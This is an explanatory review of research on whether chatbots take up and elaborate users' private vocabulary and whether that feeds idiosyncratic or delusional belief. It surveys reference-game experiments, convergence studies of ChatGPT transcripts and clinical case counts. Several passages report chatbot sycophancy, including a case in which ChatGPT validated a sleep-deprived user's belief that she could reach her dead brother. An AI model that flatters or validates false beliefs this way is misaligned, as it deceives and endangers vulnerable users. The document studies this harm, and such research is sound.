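# Lexical entrainment between chatbots and users, and its role in idiosyncratic belief

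## The question and the ideas it rests on

Lexical entrainment is the tendency of people in conversation to settle on the same words for the same things. If one colleague calls a folder "the blue folder" and another calls it "the Henderson file", both will usually soon use one of those names. Psycholinguists have studied this tendency in human conversation for decades. Chatbots now hold long conversations too, sometimes with the same person for weeks, and a small number of those people come away with beliefs that nobody around them shares. The question is whether a chatbot takes up a user's private vocabulary and builds on it, and whether that helps a loose private meaning settle into a worldview.

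In an invented example of this process, a user tells a chatbot about a run of coincidences. An old friend phoned an hour after she had dreamt of him, and the next day a stranger on the bus was reading the friend's favourite book. She has started to call this "threading". The chatbot replies that threading sounds like a striking experience and asks when it began. Some messages later, after she has mentioned a job offer, it writes that "your threading pattern" seems to pick up before big decisions. A week later, she tells the chatbot that she turned down a flat because of threading, as if it were as ordinary a reason as the rent.

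"Threading" is a private term, one whose meaning nobody outside the conversation shares. A private term can be a coined word or an ordinary word used in a special sense. Uptake is one party's reuse of a term that the other party introduced. The chatbot's first reply is an example, and so is hers if she begins to write "threading pattern" herself. Elaboration means adding new claims, distinctions or related terms to a term already in use. "Your threading pattern" assumes that the coincidences form a pattern and that the pattern belongs to her. The remark about big decisions then adds a rule for the pattern. Neither she nor the chatbot argued for any of these claims. By the end of the week she holds an idiosyncratic belief, one that few others hold and that rests on the holder's own concepts. Such a belief is not necessarily false or a sign of illness.

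The proposed process involves three claims: chatbots reuse the terms users bring (uptake), they add to those terms (elaboration), and this reuse and addition make users more convinced of whatever the terms name (belief). Transcripts can largely settle the first two claims, because researchers can count instances of both in the text. The belief claim is harder to test, because researchers have to measure how firmly users believe something before and after talking with the chatbot, and compare them with users whose chatbot didn't reuse or add to their terms.

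Any step in this chain can also fail. A chatbot might repeat "threading" while explaining that chance would produce about as many coincidences. A user might invent a mythology with a chatbot for fun and believe none of it. Or her belief might grow simply because the chatbot agrees with her, whatever words it uses. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and the shared vocabulary would be a by-product.

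The published work closest to this account is *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026). It proposes an "amplification spiral" in which sycophancy combines with two other chatbot behaviors. Chatbots mirror the form of the user's language, which corresponds roughly to uptake, and they generate content around the user's own ideas and history, which corresponds roughly to elaboration. The result would be a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's unusual beliefs and a chatbot's replies strengthen each other. Augustin and colleagues present all of this as a hypothesis, and they say that whether closer mirroring makes delusions more likely remains to be studied.

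Lexical entrainment is distinct from two related concepts, linguistic convergence and conceptual pacts. Linguistic convergence is broader and covers any measurable shift in one speaker's language towards a partner's, even in the use of function words such as "the" and "of". A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between two particular speakers on what to call a thing, and therefore how to think of it.

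Private terms are common, and most do no harm. Couples have names for their moods and bad habits that a guest wouldn't understand. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann took the spelling of "quark" from a novel by James Joyce, and George Orwell made up "doublethink" for one of his own novels. Such terms are harmless mostly because of their context. Both partners can see the mood, other physicists could look for quarks, and a novelist knows that the book is fiction. "Threading" lacks these safeguards, because the only other party using it is a chatbot that got the word from her.

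### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes such a model as having only its training and its current context to go on. The context is the text the model reads before each reply, including the conversation so far and any stored memories. No training text contains "threading" in this user's sense, so the model can get that sense only from the context.

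According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the model receives all of the previous conversation plus the new message at each turn, and its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. In the example, when the chatbot first replies, the context contains the word once, in the user's message. At the next turn, it also contains the chatbot's own use of the word. By the time "your threading pattern" appears, the model is continuing a text in which both parties have treated threading as real for some time, and the phrase fits that text. Nothing in this process checks whether threading is real, unless the model happens to produce a doubt or look something up.

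Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in context, which Anthropic puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a chat nears the limit, the application has the model summarise it, and the summary replaces the original. This can lose details. A summary might keep the word "threading" but drop the "maybe" she first attached to it, though this example is a guess. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills, so a long chat might instead make the model lose track of an early term.

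Stored memory carries a term from one conversation into the next. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a note during one chat, and the application inserts it into a later chat before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as email, depending on the plan and region. It does not retain everything, and the system selects what seems relevant to a given reply. Suppose one of the notes reads "user tracks threading". The word is then in the context of a new chat before the user types anything, even though the chat looks like a fresh start. If the chatbot brings the word up, she could easily mistake the repetition of her own term for a second opinion.

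Users can switch memory off or open a temporary chat without personalisation. A saved memory can remain even after the user deletes the chat it came from. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that context from a user's interactions often makes models more sycophantic. The study could not test the memory features of commercial products directly, because companies do not expose them through the interfaces researchers use, and how those products extract details from old chats remains unclear.

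### Delusion, psychosis and disorganised speech

Newspapers often call the harmful cases "AI psychosis", a label that combines several things psychiatrists distinguish. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its signs can include delusions, hallucinations, and disorganised speech or behaviour, among others, and it occurs in several illnesses. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions of a delusion from the two main diagnostic manuals. In the American manual, DSM-5-TR, a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture.

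An idiosyncratic belief differs from a delusion largely in how the person responds to contrary evidence. If the woman in the example keeps a diary, finds no more coincidences before big decisions than at other times, and drops the idea, she never had a delusion. Many people fall between the two. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on the safety of chatbots in mental health, mentions users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences. These are not a recognised illness, but they can be profound and destabilising.

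Disorganised speech concerns the form of what someone says, and a person can describe a full-blown delusion in well-organised sentences. A speaker with disorganised speech slides from one topic to another without a visible link or, in severe cases, becomes incoherent. Researchers try to capture this by computer with measures of semantic coherence, which is how closely successive stretches of speech or text are related in meaning. ICD-11 also counts neologisms, or newly coined words, among the signs, but a private term is not necessarily a sign of disorganised speech. The user in the example explained her word and used it consistently, and a stranger could follow her easily.

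Delusions seem to dominate the reported chatbot cases. Au Yeung and colleagues find that hallucinations are rare in them and that classical disorganised speech is not prominent. Some accounts describe users writing at great length with a chatbot and adopting its associative logic, which Au Yeung and colleagues interpret as a shared looping narrative rather than a breakdown in the user's own thinking. Some researchers therefore prefer the name "AI-associated delusions". Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" because "associated" leaves the question of cause open.

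### Where the concern came from

In an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility that chatbots could set off psychosis in people already prone to it. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* recounts that the idea began as a gut feeling after he had spent some time trying out ChatGPT. According to the summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that a chatbot seems alive while the user knows it is a machine, and that this dissonance could trigger psychosis in such people, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. The editorial illustrated the danger with imagined patients because there were no verified ones. These accounts of the hypothesis do not mention shared vocabulary.

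Letters from users and their relatives followed, then press reports. In 2025 Østergaard returned to the subject and called for clinical case reports, patient interviews and experiments. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that this opinion "is quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first case reports, from San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who, after 36 hours without sleep, asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. She pressed it to "unlock" information about him. The chatbot warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Later it assured her that she was not crazy, that "the door didn't lock", and that she only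 needed to knock again "in the right rhythm". The chatbot seems to have based the image of the door on her word "unlock", but this is only a plausible reading, since the case report quotes only fragments of the log.

Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with treatment but returned three months later, that time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant, was short of sleep both times, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped the first delusions to form, but accept that in other cases its role may be coincidental. A later report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a case with similarly mixed causes, in which the chatbot reinterpreted a manic patient's experiences as a spiritual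 awakening but drugs had triggered the psychosis.

### How common the problem appears to be

The largest count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 for notes that mentioned AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand. They counted a patient as a case if chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, and found 28 cases, or about one in 7,700 of the patients searched. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

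Of the 28 cases, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. However, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so a first episode does not mean the person was previously healthy. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggested in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that the pattern arises because early psychosis is confusing and people in it are "hungry for answers". If Sheffield is right, these may also be the people who most need a name for what is happening to them.

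The Vanderbilt rate is low partly because Bergson and colleagues divided by everyone in mental health care, including people without psychosis and people who had never used a chatbot, and could count only cases that a clinician had recorded. A Danish search with a broader definition of harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions, found 38 patients among nearly 54,000, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is about one in 1,400. Østergaard, who led the search, calls the result the tip of the iceberg. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous reports in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the wave of such patients he expected after reading the news never came.

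In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Au Yeung and colleagues calculate to be roughly 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues say their own figure converges with OpenAI's. The agreement means less than it seems to, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a given week, whatever the cause, and people with psychosis use chatbots like everyone else.

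The Vanderbilt team also sorted its cases by the chatbot's role, using a typology that Torous helped to write. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, in six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it had set off new symptoms in someone previously well. One case fitted no category. The team placed no cases in the fourth category, "coauthor", which covers chatbots that develop a harmful narrative with the user through repeated dialogue. This category is the closest of the four to the elaboration claim, so its absence is evidence against the idea that such co-writing is common among psychiatric patients. The evidence is weak, however, because the raters worked from clinicians' notes, which would include a word like "threading" only if someone had thought to record it.

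## How pairs settle on shared names, and whether chatbots do

Psycholinguists can observe in the laboratory how two parties come to share a vocabulary, a process that hospital records contain little information about. Since the 1960s they have used a game in which one person repeatedly describes odd-looking figures to another until the pair has names for them. Researchers now have language models play the same game, so they can compare a model directly with a person in the same role.

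### The repeated reference game

The figures are usually tangrams, which are made from a few flat triangles and other simple pieces. Many look vaguely like a person or an animal, but none has a standard name. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes a classic version of the experiment. Two students sit with a screen between them, each with the same twelve figures on cards. One student, the director, has the cards in a set order, while the other, the matcher, has them shuffled. The director describes the figures one position at a time, and the matcher can answer or ask questions until both think the right card is in place. The experimenters then check the result, reshuffle both sets and start again, for a total of six trials. Because the same figures recur in every trial, the transcripts show how the name for each figure changes.

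Eight pairs of Stanford students played the game. On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth trial the director called it "the ice skater", and kept that name for the remaining trials. Directors averaged 41 words per figure on the first trial and eight on the last. Their turns per figure fell from almost four to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

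Practice with the figures cannot explain all of this shortening, because earlier research had found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also compared descriptions within each trial. As the matcher places more cards, fewer remain, so a director needs fewer words to single one out. Descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each position on the first trial, but by only 0.4 on the last. By then the directors were using a settled name regardless of which other cards were left.

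In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' account, pairs settle on a name through presentation and acceptance. When one director said "the rabbit" and the matcher only said "uh", the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher then said okay. Letting the conversation move on also counts as acceptance. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) say that once both people accept that the listener has understood, that understanding becomes part of their common ground. But a listener who lets the conversation move on may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand. In the game, the experimenters catch such mistakes by checking the cards.

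### Sharing a word and sharing its meaning

Two people can use the same word and mean different things by it. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) studied both words and meanings with a computer maze game. Two players in separate rooms each saw the maze but only their own position in it. Gates blocked some of the paths, and a player could change them only by guiding the partner onto particular squares, so the players had to keep telling each other where they were. Across 56 games, players gave 1,396 descriptions of locations.

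To do this, some players described a route ("go two along and two up"), while others gave coordinates such as "C 4", counted along a line of squares, or picked out a shape in the maze. Among 20 pairs who played more than once, both players favoured the same method in ten pairs in the first game and 19 in the second. By chance, about six pairs would have matched.

Pairs also gave ordinary words special senses. One pair might use "row" only for vertical lines of squares, while another used it only for horizontal ones. Choosing one expression also constrained the choice of others. Players who said "row two" called the bottom row "row one", whereas players who said "the second row from the bottom" could call it "the bottom row". Garrod and Anderson conclude that each pair had developed a small local language based on a shared mental picture of the maze.

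"Row" in this vertical sense is a private term, but one that the two players could always test by moving through the maze.

### What makes a conceptual pact more than repetition

If speakers simply chose the shortest name that worked, they would drop a longer name once they no longer needed it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested this in experiments published in 1996, which Brennan (1996) summarises in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*. Pairs of people lined up matching sets of picture cards. At first the set contained only one fish, so "the fish" was enough. Then the experimenters added other fish, and speakers needed a longer name, such as "the rainbow fish". Finally, the experimenters removed the extra fish.

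Speakers often kept the longer name anyway. In two experiments, they used exactly the same term as before 46% to 52% of the time, even though they had referred to about eleven other things in between. Even "the big red dog with the tongue" and "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" counted as different terms. Speakers were also more likely to keep a name after using it for four rounds than after using it for one.

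In another experiment, speakers who continued with the same partner tended to keep the longer name, while those given a new partner more often switched to the simple one. Brennan and Clark call the name a conceptual pact because a speaker doesn't automatically carry it over to someone else. Speakers can also easily drop a pact when it stops being useful.

People often give more detail than a listener needs, with or without a shared history, so part of the persistence could be ordinary wordiness. The effect of changing partners is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't prove that speakers keep a mental record of who agreed to what. In one exchange, an experienced player began to describe "a fish with different colors", and the newcomer said "yeah" before the end. From then on they both said "fish". The newcomer's reaction may largely explain why they settled on the shorter name.

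### Why people converge

Psychologists have three main explanations for such convergence. The simplest is automatic priming, which Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod made central to a theory of dialogue in 2004. Hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve, so the listener is more likely to use it next, without having to think about the partner. In their theory, agreement in words also encourages agreement in grammar and eventually in how the speakers picture the situation. *The Challenge of Dialogue* illustrates this with a maze-game exchange in which two players end up with the same wording and, apparently, the same understanding. But they got there only after a worried question exposed their confusion, so even this example involves more than automatic priming.

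Brennan and Clark give more weight to agreement. A speaker proposes a way of seeing something, and the partner accepts or changes it. This explains why speakers may change names with a new partner. Priming alone does not predict that change, since the speaker has heard the old name just as often and as recently.

The third explanation is social accommodation. People tend to speak more like those they like or want to please, and sometimes less like those they don't. This probably matters more for accent and style than for the names of tangrams, where a shared name has an obvious practical use.

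These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things about the woman in the "threading" example. If priming were the main cause, she would pick up the chatbot's phrases whatever she thought of it. If agreement were the main cause, she would pick them up because she thought the chatbot had understood her. If accommodation were the main cause, her fondness for the chatbot would matter most.

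### People adopt a computer's words too

Brennan also reports two experiments in which people asked questions of what they thought was a computer database. A hidden experimenter controlled the answers and sometimes replaced the user's word with another. For example, a user might ask what college Aida attends, and the system would answer that "the school Aida attends is Williams". Users switched to the system's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking, even though the answer showed that their own word had worked. If the system first asked whether by "college" they meant "school", they switched 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking.

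Users were more likely to use the system's word for an item when they mentioned it again immediately than after a delay (72% versus 59% with typed questions, counting both kinds of correction). The drop is consistent with priming, whose effect should fade over time. But the delayed rate is still high, which suggests that users were also choosing the system's words deliberately.

Later experiments varied only what people believed about their partner. For *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011), Branigan, Pickering and colleagues told participants they were playing a picture-naming game with a person or with a computer, though a script produced every reply. Participants tended to repeat the names their partner used, in both typed and spoken versions of the game. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Pickering, Branigan and colleagues, 2010) concluded that people can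 converge even more with computers than with each other, partly to be understood.

Brennan mentions a proposal that people copied a system's terms because they expected it to be inflexible and wanted to avoid errors. That motive may be weaker now, since a modern chatbot copes with almost any wording. Users could still be primed, and they could still take an unexplained change of wording as a correction. A chatbot that turns "threading" into "your threading pattern" replaces the user's term without comment, as the earlier system did when it turned "college" into "school", but it also adds a claim that the threading forms a pattern.

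### What happens when a language model plays

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, play a typed version of the tangram game. Each pair was made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each. Partners took turns as director and matcher, and after every round they saw whether the matcher had picked the right figure. They played 50 rounds in five blocks, and each of the ten figures came up once per block. The 109 human participants did not know in advance whether their partner was a person.

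Jones and colleagues measured accuracy, length and word overlap. To calculate overlap, they compared a pair's description of a figure with its description of the same figure in the previous block, and divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both descriptions by the number that appeared in either. "The ice skater" followed by "ice skater" would score two thirds.

| Pair | Accuracy, start to end | Words per description, start to end | Overlap at end |
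|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Down to about 30 | 0.30 |

The human pairs behaved much as the Stanford students had. The GPT-5 pairs became almost perfect, but they used long geometric descriptions that barely got shorter. The mixed pairs improved a little but remained well behind both. A 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, which Jones and colleagues discuss, used a game with pictures of baskets and also found that mixed pairs failed to form conventions.

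Part of the trouble was that people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 listed triangles and angles. In the mixed pairs, the person often offered a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt, though adopting it would have helped. Other directors repeated more of a description if it had succeeded the last time, but GPT-5 did not reliably do this when its partner was human.

A second experiment tested whether the problem was only one of style. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Descriptions in its games with people were now as short as those between two people, and accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy and overlap both stayed below the level of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well with short descriptions, although Jones and colleagues had not planned that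 comparison.

Jones and colleagues infer that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, as well as be able to repeat each other. Two copies of one model have this similarity from the start. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it, and GPT-5 may just be worse at seeing tangrams the way people do. They also suggest that people's social conversations with language models will lack the common ground that human conversations develop, but one model's trouble with ten geometric figures is weak evidence for a claim about conversations in general.

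### A test with strangers

Two speakers can use many of the same words without having agreed on any of them. Two strangers asked to describe a red bicycle will both say "red" and "bicycle". To find out whether shared history matters, researchers need to know how much the same speakers' words would have overlapped without it.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, did this with pseudo-dyads, which are artificial pairs made from the transcripts of real ones. Suppose Anna and Ben spent a game calling one figure "the batman", while Carla and Dev called it "the bird". The researchers match a round in which Anna and Ben discuss the figure with one in which Carla and Dev do, then compare words across the two pairs. The matched rounds are never more than two rounds apart in the game, and the researchers also try to match the number of turns and whether the guess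 succeeded. The people being compared have all described the figure before, but they have never played with each other. If overlap comes from a pact, it should fall sharply in these artificial pairs.

Wang and colleagues used recordings of 42 human pairs playing a tangram game and grouped near-equivalent shared expressions, so that "angular shape" and "angled form" counted as one. About one in five turns in the real pairs contained a shared expression, whereas turns in the artificial pairs rarely did. The 21 artificial pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total, and most had none.

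The 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies gave a very different result. Each copy's expressions overlapped about as much with those of a copy it had not talked to as with those of its own partner. The share of turns with a shared expression averaged 97.9% in the real pairs and 98.2% in the artificial ones.

GPT-5's wordiness explains much of this. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with seven for people. Human players might say "the batman", while GPT-5 would write something like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Almost any two descriptions of that length and style will share a phrase. Every copy also draws on the same training, so even copies that have never interacted have much in common.

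The same wordiness pushed scores so close to 100% that the measure had almost no room to register an extra effect of shared history. Another measure, the amount of shared material in each round, was slightly higher for real GPT-5 pairs than for artificial ones in the middle of the game. The GPT-5 copies also had fewer chances to develop names, because a session stopped whenever a model gave away the target's label. They referred to each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Wang and colleagues show that raw overlap is poor evidence of agreement between models, but their evidence that GPT-5 never adapts to a partner is weaker.

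Jones and colleagues' results keep that possibility open. Their GPT-5 pairs started at 56% accuracy and climbed to 99%, so something in the shared history must have helped. In Wang and colleagues' version, GPT-5 used a setting that allows more reasoning before each answer. It succeeded in about 96% of its first 20 rounds, so it had little to gain from a pact. Its success rate fell in later rounds, even though the copies had more history to draw on.

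### Training models to form conventions

Ordinary models can learn to get better at settling on shared names. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tested models on a game without pictures, to rule out trouble with images as the cause of failure. In each of 24 rounds, the speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects without using its name. Off-the-shelf versions of Claude, GPT, Gemma and Llama from 2024 did not settle on shorter names. Many wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words.

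Hua and colleagues then trained Gemma and Llama on examples from 2,000 television scripts in which a character mentions something in full and later refers to it more briefly. The models were trained to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for later ones, and to produce a marker before anything already mentioned. Gemma then shortened its messages by 26% over a game and Llama by 14%, though neither had practised the game. People still did better, but the human benchmark makes people look better than they were because it leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues excluded them on the grounds that they had probably misread the instructions.

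Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model without using human conversations. One model described a picture in several ways, and another guessed which picture each description referred to. They then trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that was longer or led to a wrong one. In later games with people, the trained model shortened its descriptions of photographs by 41% from start to finish, while its partners guessed correctly more often. Its descriptions of tangrams shortened by 29%.

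Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model only for correct guesses, it reused its words but wrote slightly longer messages over time. When they trained one only for brevity, it became so terse that a simulated listener did little better than chance. The usual training of chatbots seems to lack this balance, since it rewards answers that people like and tends to make those answers longer.

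In these games the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the names came from the model. The research shows that a person can follow a model's conventions, but not whether a model trained this way would also adopt a person's names, which uptake requires.

### From naming pictures to open conversation

A model can evidently repeat a word without having agreed on its meaning with its partner. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of GPT-5 models used the same expressions whether or not they had a shared past, and a person paired with GPT-5 could not count on it to keep a name that had worked. A chatbot's use of the word "threading" is therefore not evidence by itself that the chatbot and the user mean the same thing by it, or that the chatbot has a stable idea of what counts as threading.

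Such a mismatch is harder to notice in open conversation than in the game. The tangram players look at the same figures, and they learn from a wrong guess that a description has failed. The chatbot has only the user's account of her coincidences, and neither of them makes a guess that could reveal a misunderstanding. The chatbot can use "threading" slightly differently each time, and the conversation still runs smoothly as long as each reply makes sense on its own.

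People may also be poor judges of whether they have been understood. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants mistook the version of GPT-5 that wrote short analogies for a human 59% of the time, despite its weaker coordination. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' account, continuing the conversation signals acceptance, and a chatbot nearly always continues. A user following the normal rules of conversation could reasonably take its next fluent sentence as a sign that it has checked "threading" in some way and accepted it.

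In other respects, the game may understate how readily models adopt a partner's words in a chat. GPT-5 had to look at a shape, recall what a partner had called it ten or so rounds earlier, and choose that name over its own description. A chatbot answering a message about threading can take the word from the message and has no picture to describe. Wang and colleagues advise caution in applying results from such games to open-ended conversation. The rate of uptake in real chats needs to be measured separately.

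The game also didn't make any of the Stanford students believe that a few triangles were an ice skater. They agreed to see the figure that way for half an hour because it was useful. Testing whether a label changes what people believe about the things it covers requires different experiments.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with strangers suggests how to read a transcript. The chatbot can only have got "threading" from this user, but it might say "pattern" to anyone who described a run of coincidences. Researchers could check by giving it similar stories from other people. The user sees only her own chat, so she can't tell a stock phrase from a response to her in particular.

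## How far chatbots take up users' words, and why

In ordinary chats, chatbots repeat users' words more readily than users repeat chatbots' words. Several studies of transcripts suggest this, including one in which ChatGPT's score for reusing nouns was about three times its users' score. Part of the difference arises because chatbots write long replies and because any answer shares some words with its question. There is less evidence for words that users have made up.

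### A score for convergence

Simply counting shared words would mislead. A chatbot that says "data" in every reply will also say it to users who have just said "data", without having adapted to anyone. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, therefore used a score that Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee published in 2011. For a speaker B who replies to a speaker A, and a feature t such as a particular word, the score is

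Conv(B to A, t) = P(B's reply has t, given that A's message has t) − P(B's reply has t)

The first probability is how often B uses the word straight after A has used it, and the second is how often B uses it in general. A score of zero means A's use of the word makes no difference. A negative score means B tends to avoid the word after A has used it.

In 1,000 invented exchanges, 50 user messages contain the noun "market", and the chatbot repeats it in 30 of its replies to them, or 60%. Across all 1,000 exchanges, 80 replies contain the word, or 8%, so the chatbot's score is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. Users repeat the word after 12 of the chatbot's 80 uses, or 15%, and write it in 5% of all their messages, so their score is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Because each direction has its own score, researchers can see who is adapting to whom.

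### What the transcripts show

Blevins applied the score to WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 chats in each of eight languages, each with two to ten exchanges. Blevins took the 100 most frequent nouns in each language and, where a suitable dictionary existed, kept only those with a synonym, so that the speaker could have chosen a different word. The function words fell into nine classes, such as articles and negations. Blevins compared the chats with two collections of human conversation, one of everyday dialogues from websites for English learners and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

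| Who is replying (in English) | Common nouns | Function words | Negations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | .442 | .068 | .213 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | .141 | .035 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .132 | .036 | No reliable effect |
| People in technical support chats | About .10 | About .02 | No reliable effect |

ChatGPT's noun score is far above the others, while users take up ChatGPT's nouns about as much as people take up each other's. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in every language, with noun scores from .360 in Turkish to .590 in Chinese, while its users' scores ranged from .107 to .144.

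Function words score low for everyone, and for ChatGPT this is probably partly because of how the score is calculated. A 200-word reply will contain a preposition whatever the user wrote, so the two probabilities in the formula are almost equal. Many replies contain no negation, so the user's wording can have more effect on whether one appears.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found the same imbalance with a different method in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They measured how similar each message's mix of function words was to that of the partner's previous message, then subtracted its similarity to a message from another, randomly chosen conversation. The difference was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for its users.

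Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, analysed 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They tested whether one party's past style helped predict the other's next message. By this test, chatbots adapted to users more often than users adapted to chatbots. The reported rates were 64% to 72% for chatbots and 25% to 31% for users, depending on national culture.

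This evidence is weaker than the number of conversations suggests. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, the conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, and each participant continued with the model whose opening reply they had rated highest. Three or four turns provide little data for a prediction test, and participants may have chosen chatbots that already sounded like them.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of a much larger collection of 148,484 chats from mainland China and Hong Kong, found that meaning converged in about 77% of cases but wording diverged in about 57%. It too found that the AI adapted more than users did. These results can still be consistent with a high noun score. A chatbot that repeats "market" once in 200 words of formal explanation has taken up the user's noun, even if its wording and the user's grow less alike overall.

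### Early uptake, then little change

Across the eight languages, Blevins found no general tendency for chatbots to repeat more of their users' words as a chat went on, as would be expected if repetition led to more repetition. The score for ChatGPT's English nouns rose by only about .008 per turn, or less than .08 over a ten-turn chat. In Chinese, it fell by about .05 per turn.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the difference in similarity was 0.171. The difference averaged 0.068 over the next ten turns, with no further trend. This suggests that the chatbot would probably use "threading" at once or not at all. A steady rate of reuse can still have a cumulative effect, because every repetition stays in the context.

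Ten turns is also short compared with the weeks of conversation in the reported cases of delusion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had models talk to each other for longer, and the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose while the range of vocabulary shrank. The meaning did not become more repetitive to the same degree. No person took part, so this shows what models can do without the new topics that human users often introduce.

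### How much is topic and length

The formula behind ChatGPT's noun score of .442 removes a chatbot's general tendency to use a word, but it cannot remove the effect of the topic, which makes both parties more likely to use the same nouns. The score therefore does not mean that ChatGPT defers to its users' choice of words nearly half the time. In the Chinese results, for example, the nouns behind the highest score include the words for "diabetes", "triangle" and "firewall", and a reply to a question about diabetes can hardly avoid the word.

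Message length adds to the problem. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median reply was 271. A user who follows up with "and in Leeds?" leaves out the chatbot's word "market" because the message is so short, not because they have rejected the word. A long reply will probably mention most of the nouns in the question.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, made a fairer comparison by putting a person and a model at the same point in the same conversation. They took existing dialogues, had a model write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards, and compared the model's lines with what the person had originally said. The dialogues were everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. They tested sixteen models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and limited each line to 40 tokens.

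The models still repeated more than people did. In 79% of the comparisons, the model took a larger share of its words from the previous turn than the person did. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday dialogues and found that all 16 models were closer in vocabulary to the previous turn than the human reply was, by an average of between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap looks much smaller than the one in WildChat, though the measures are not directly comparable. It also depends on the setting, since in the radio interviews the models often repeated fewer words and names than the people did.

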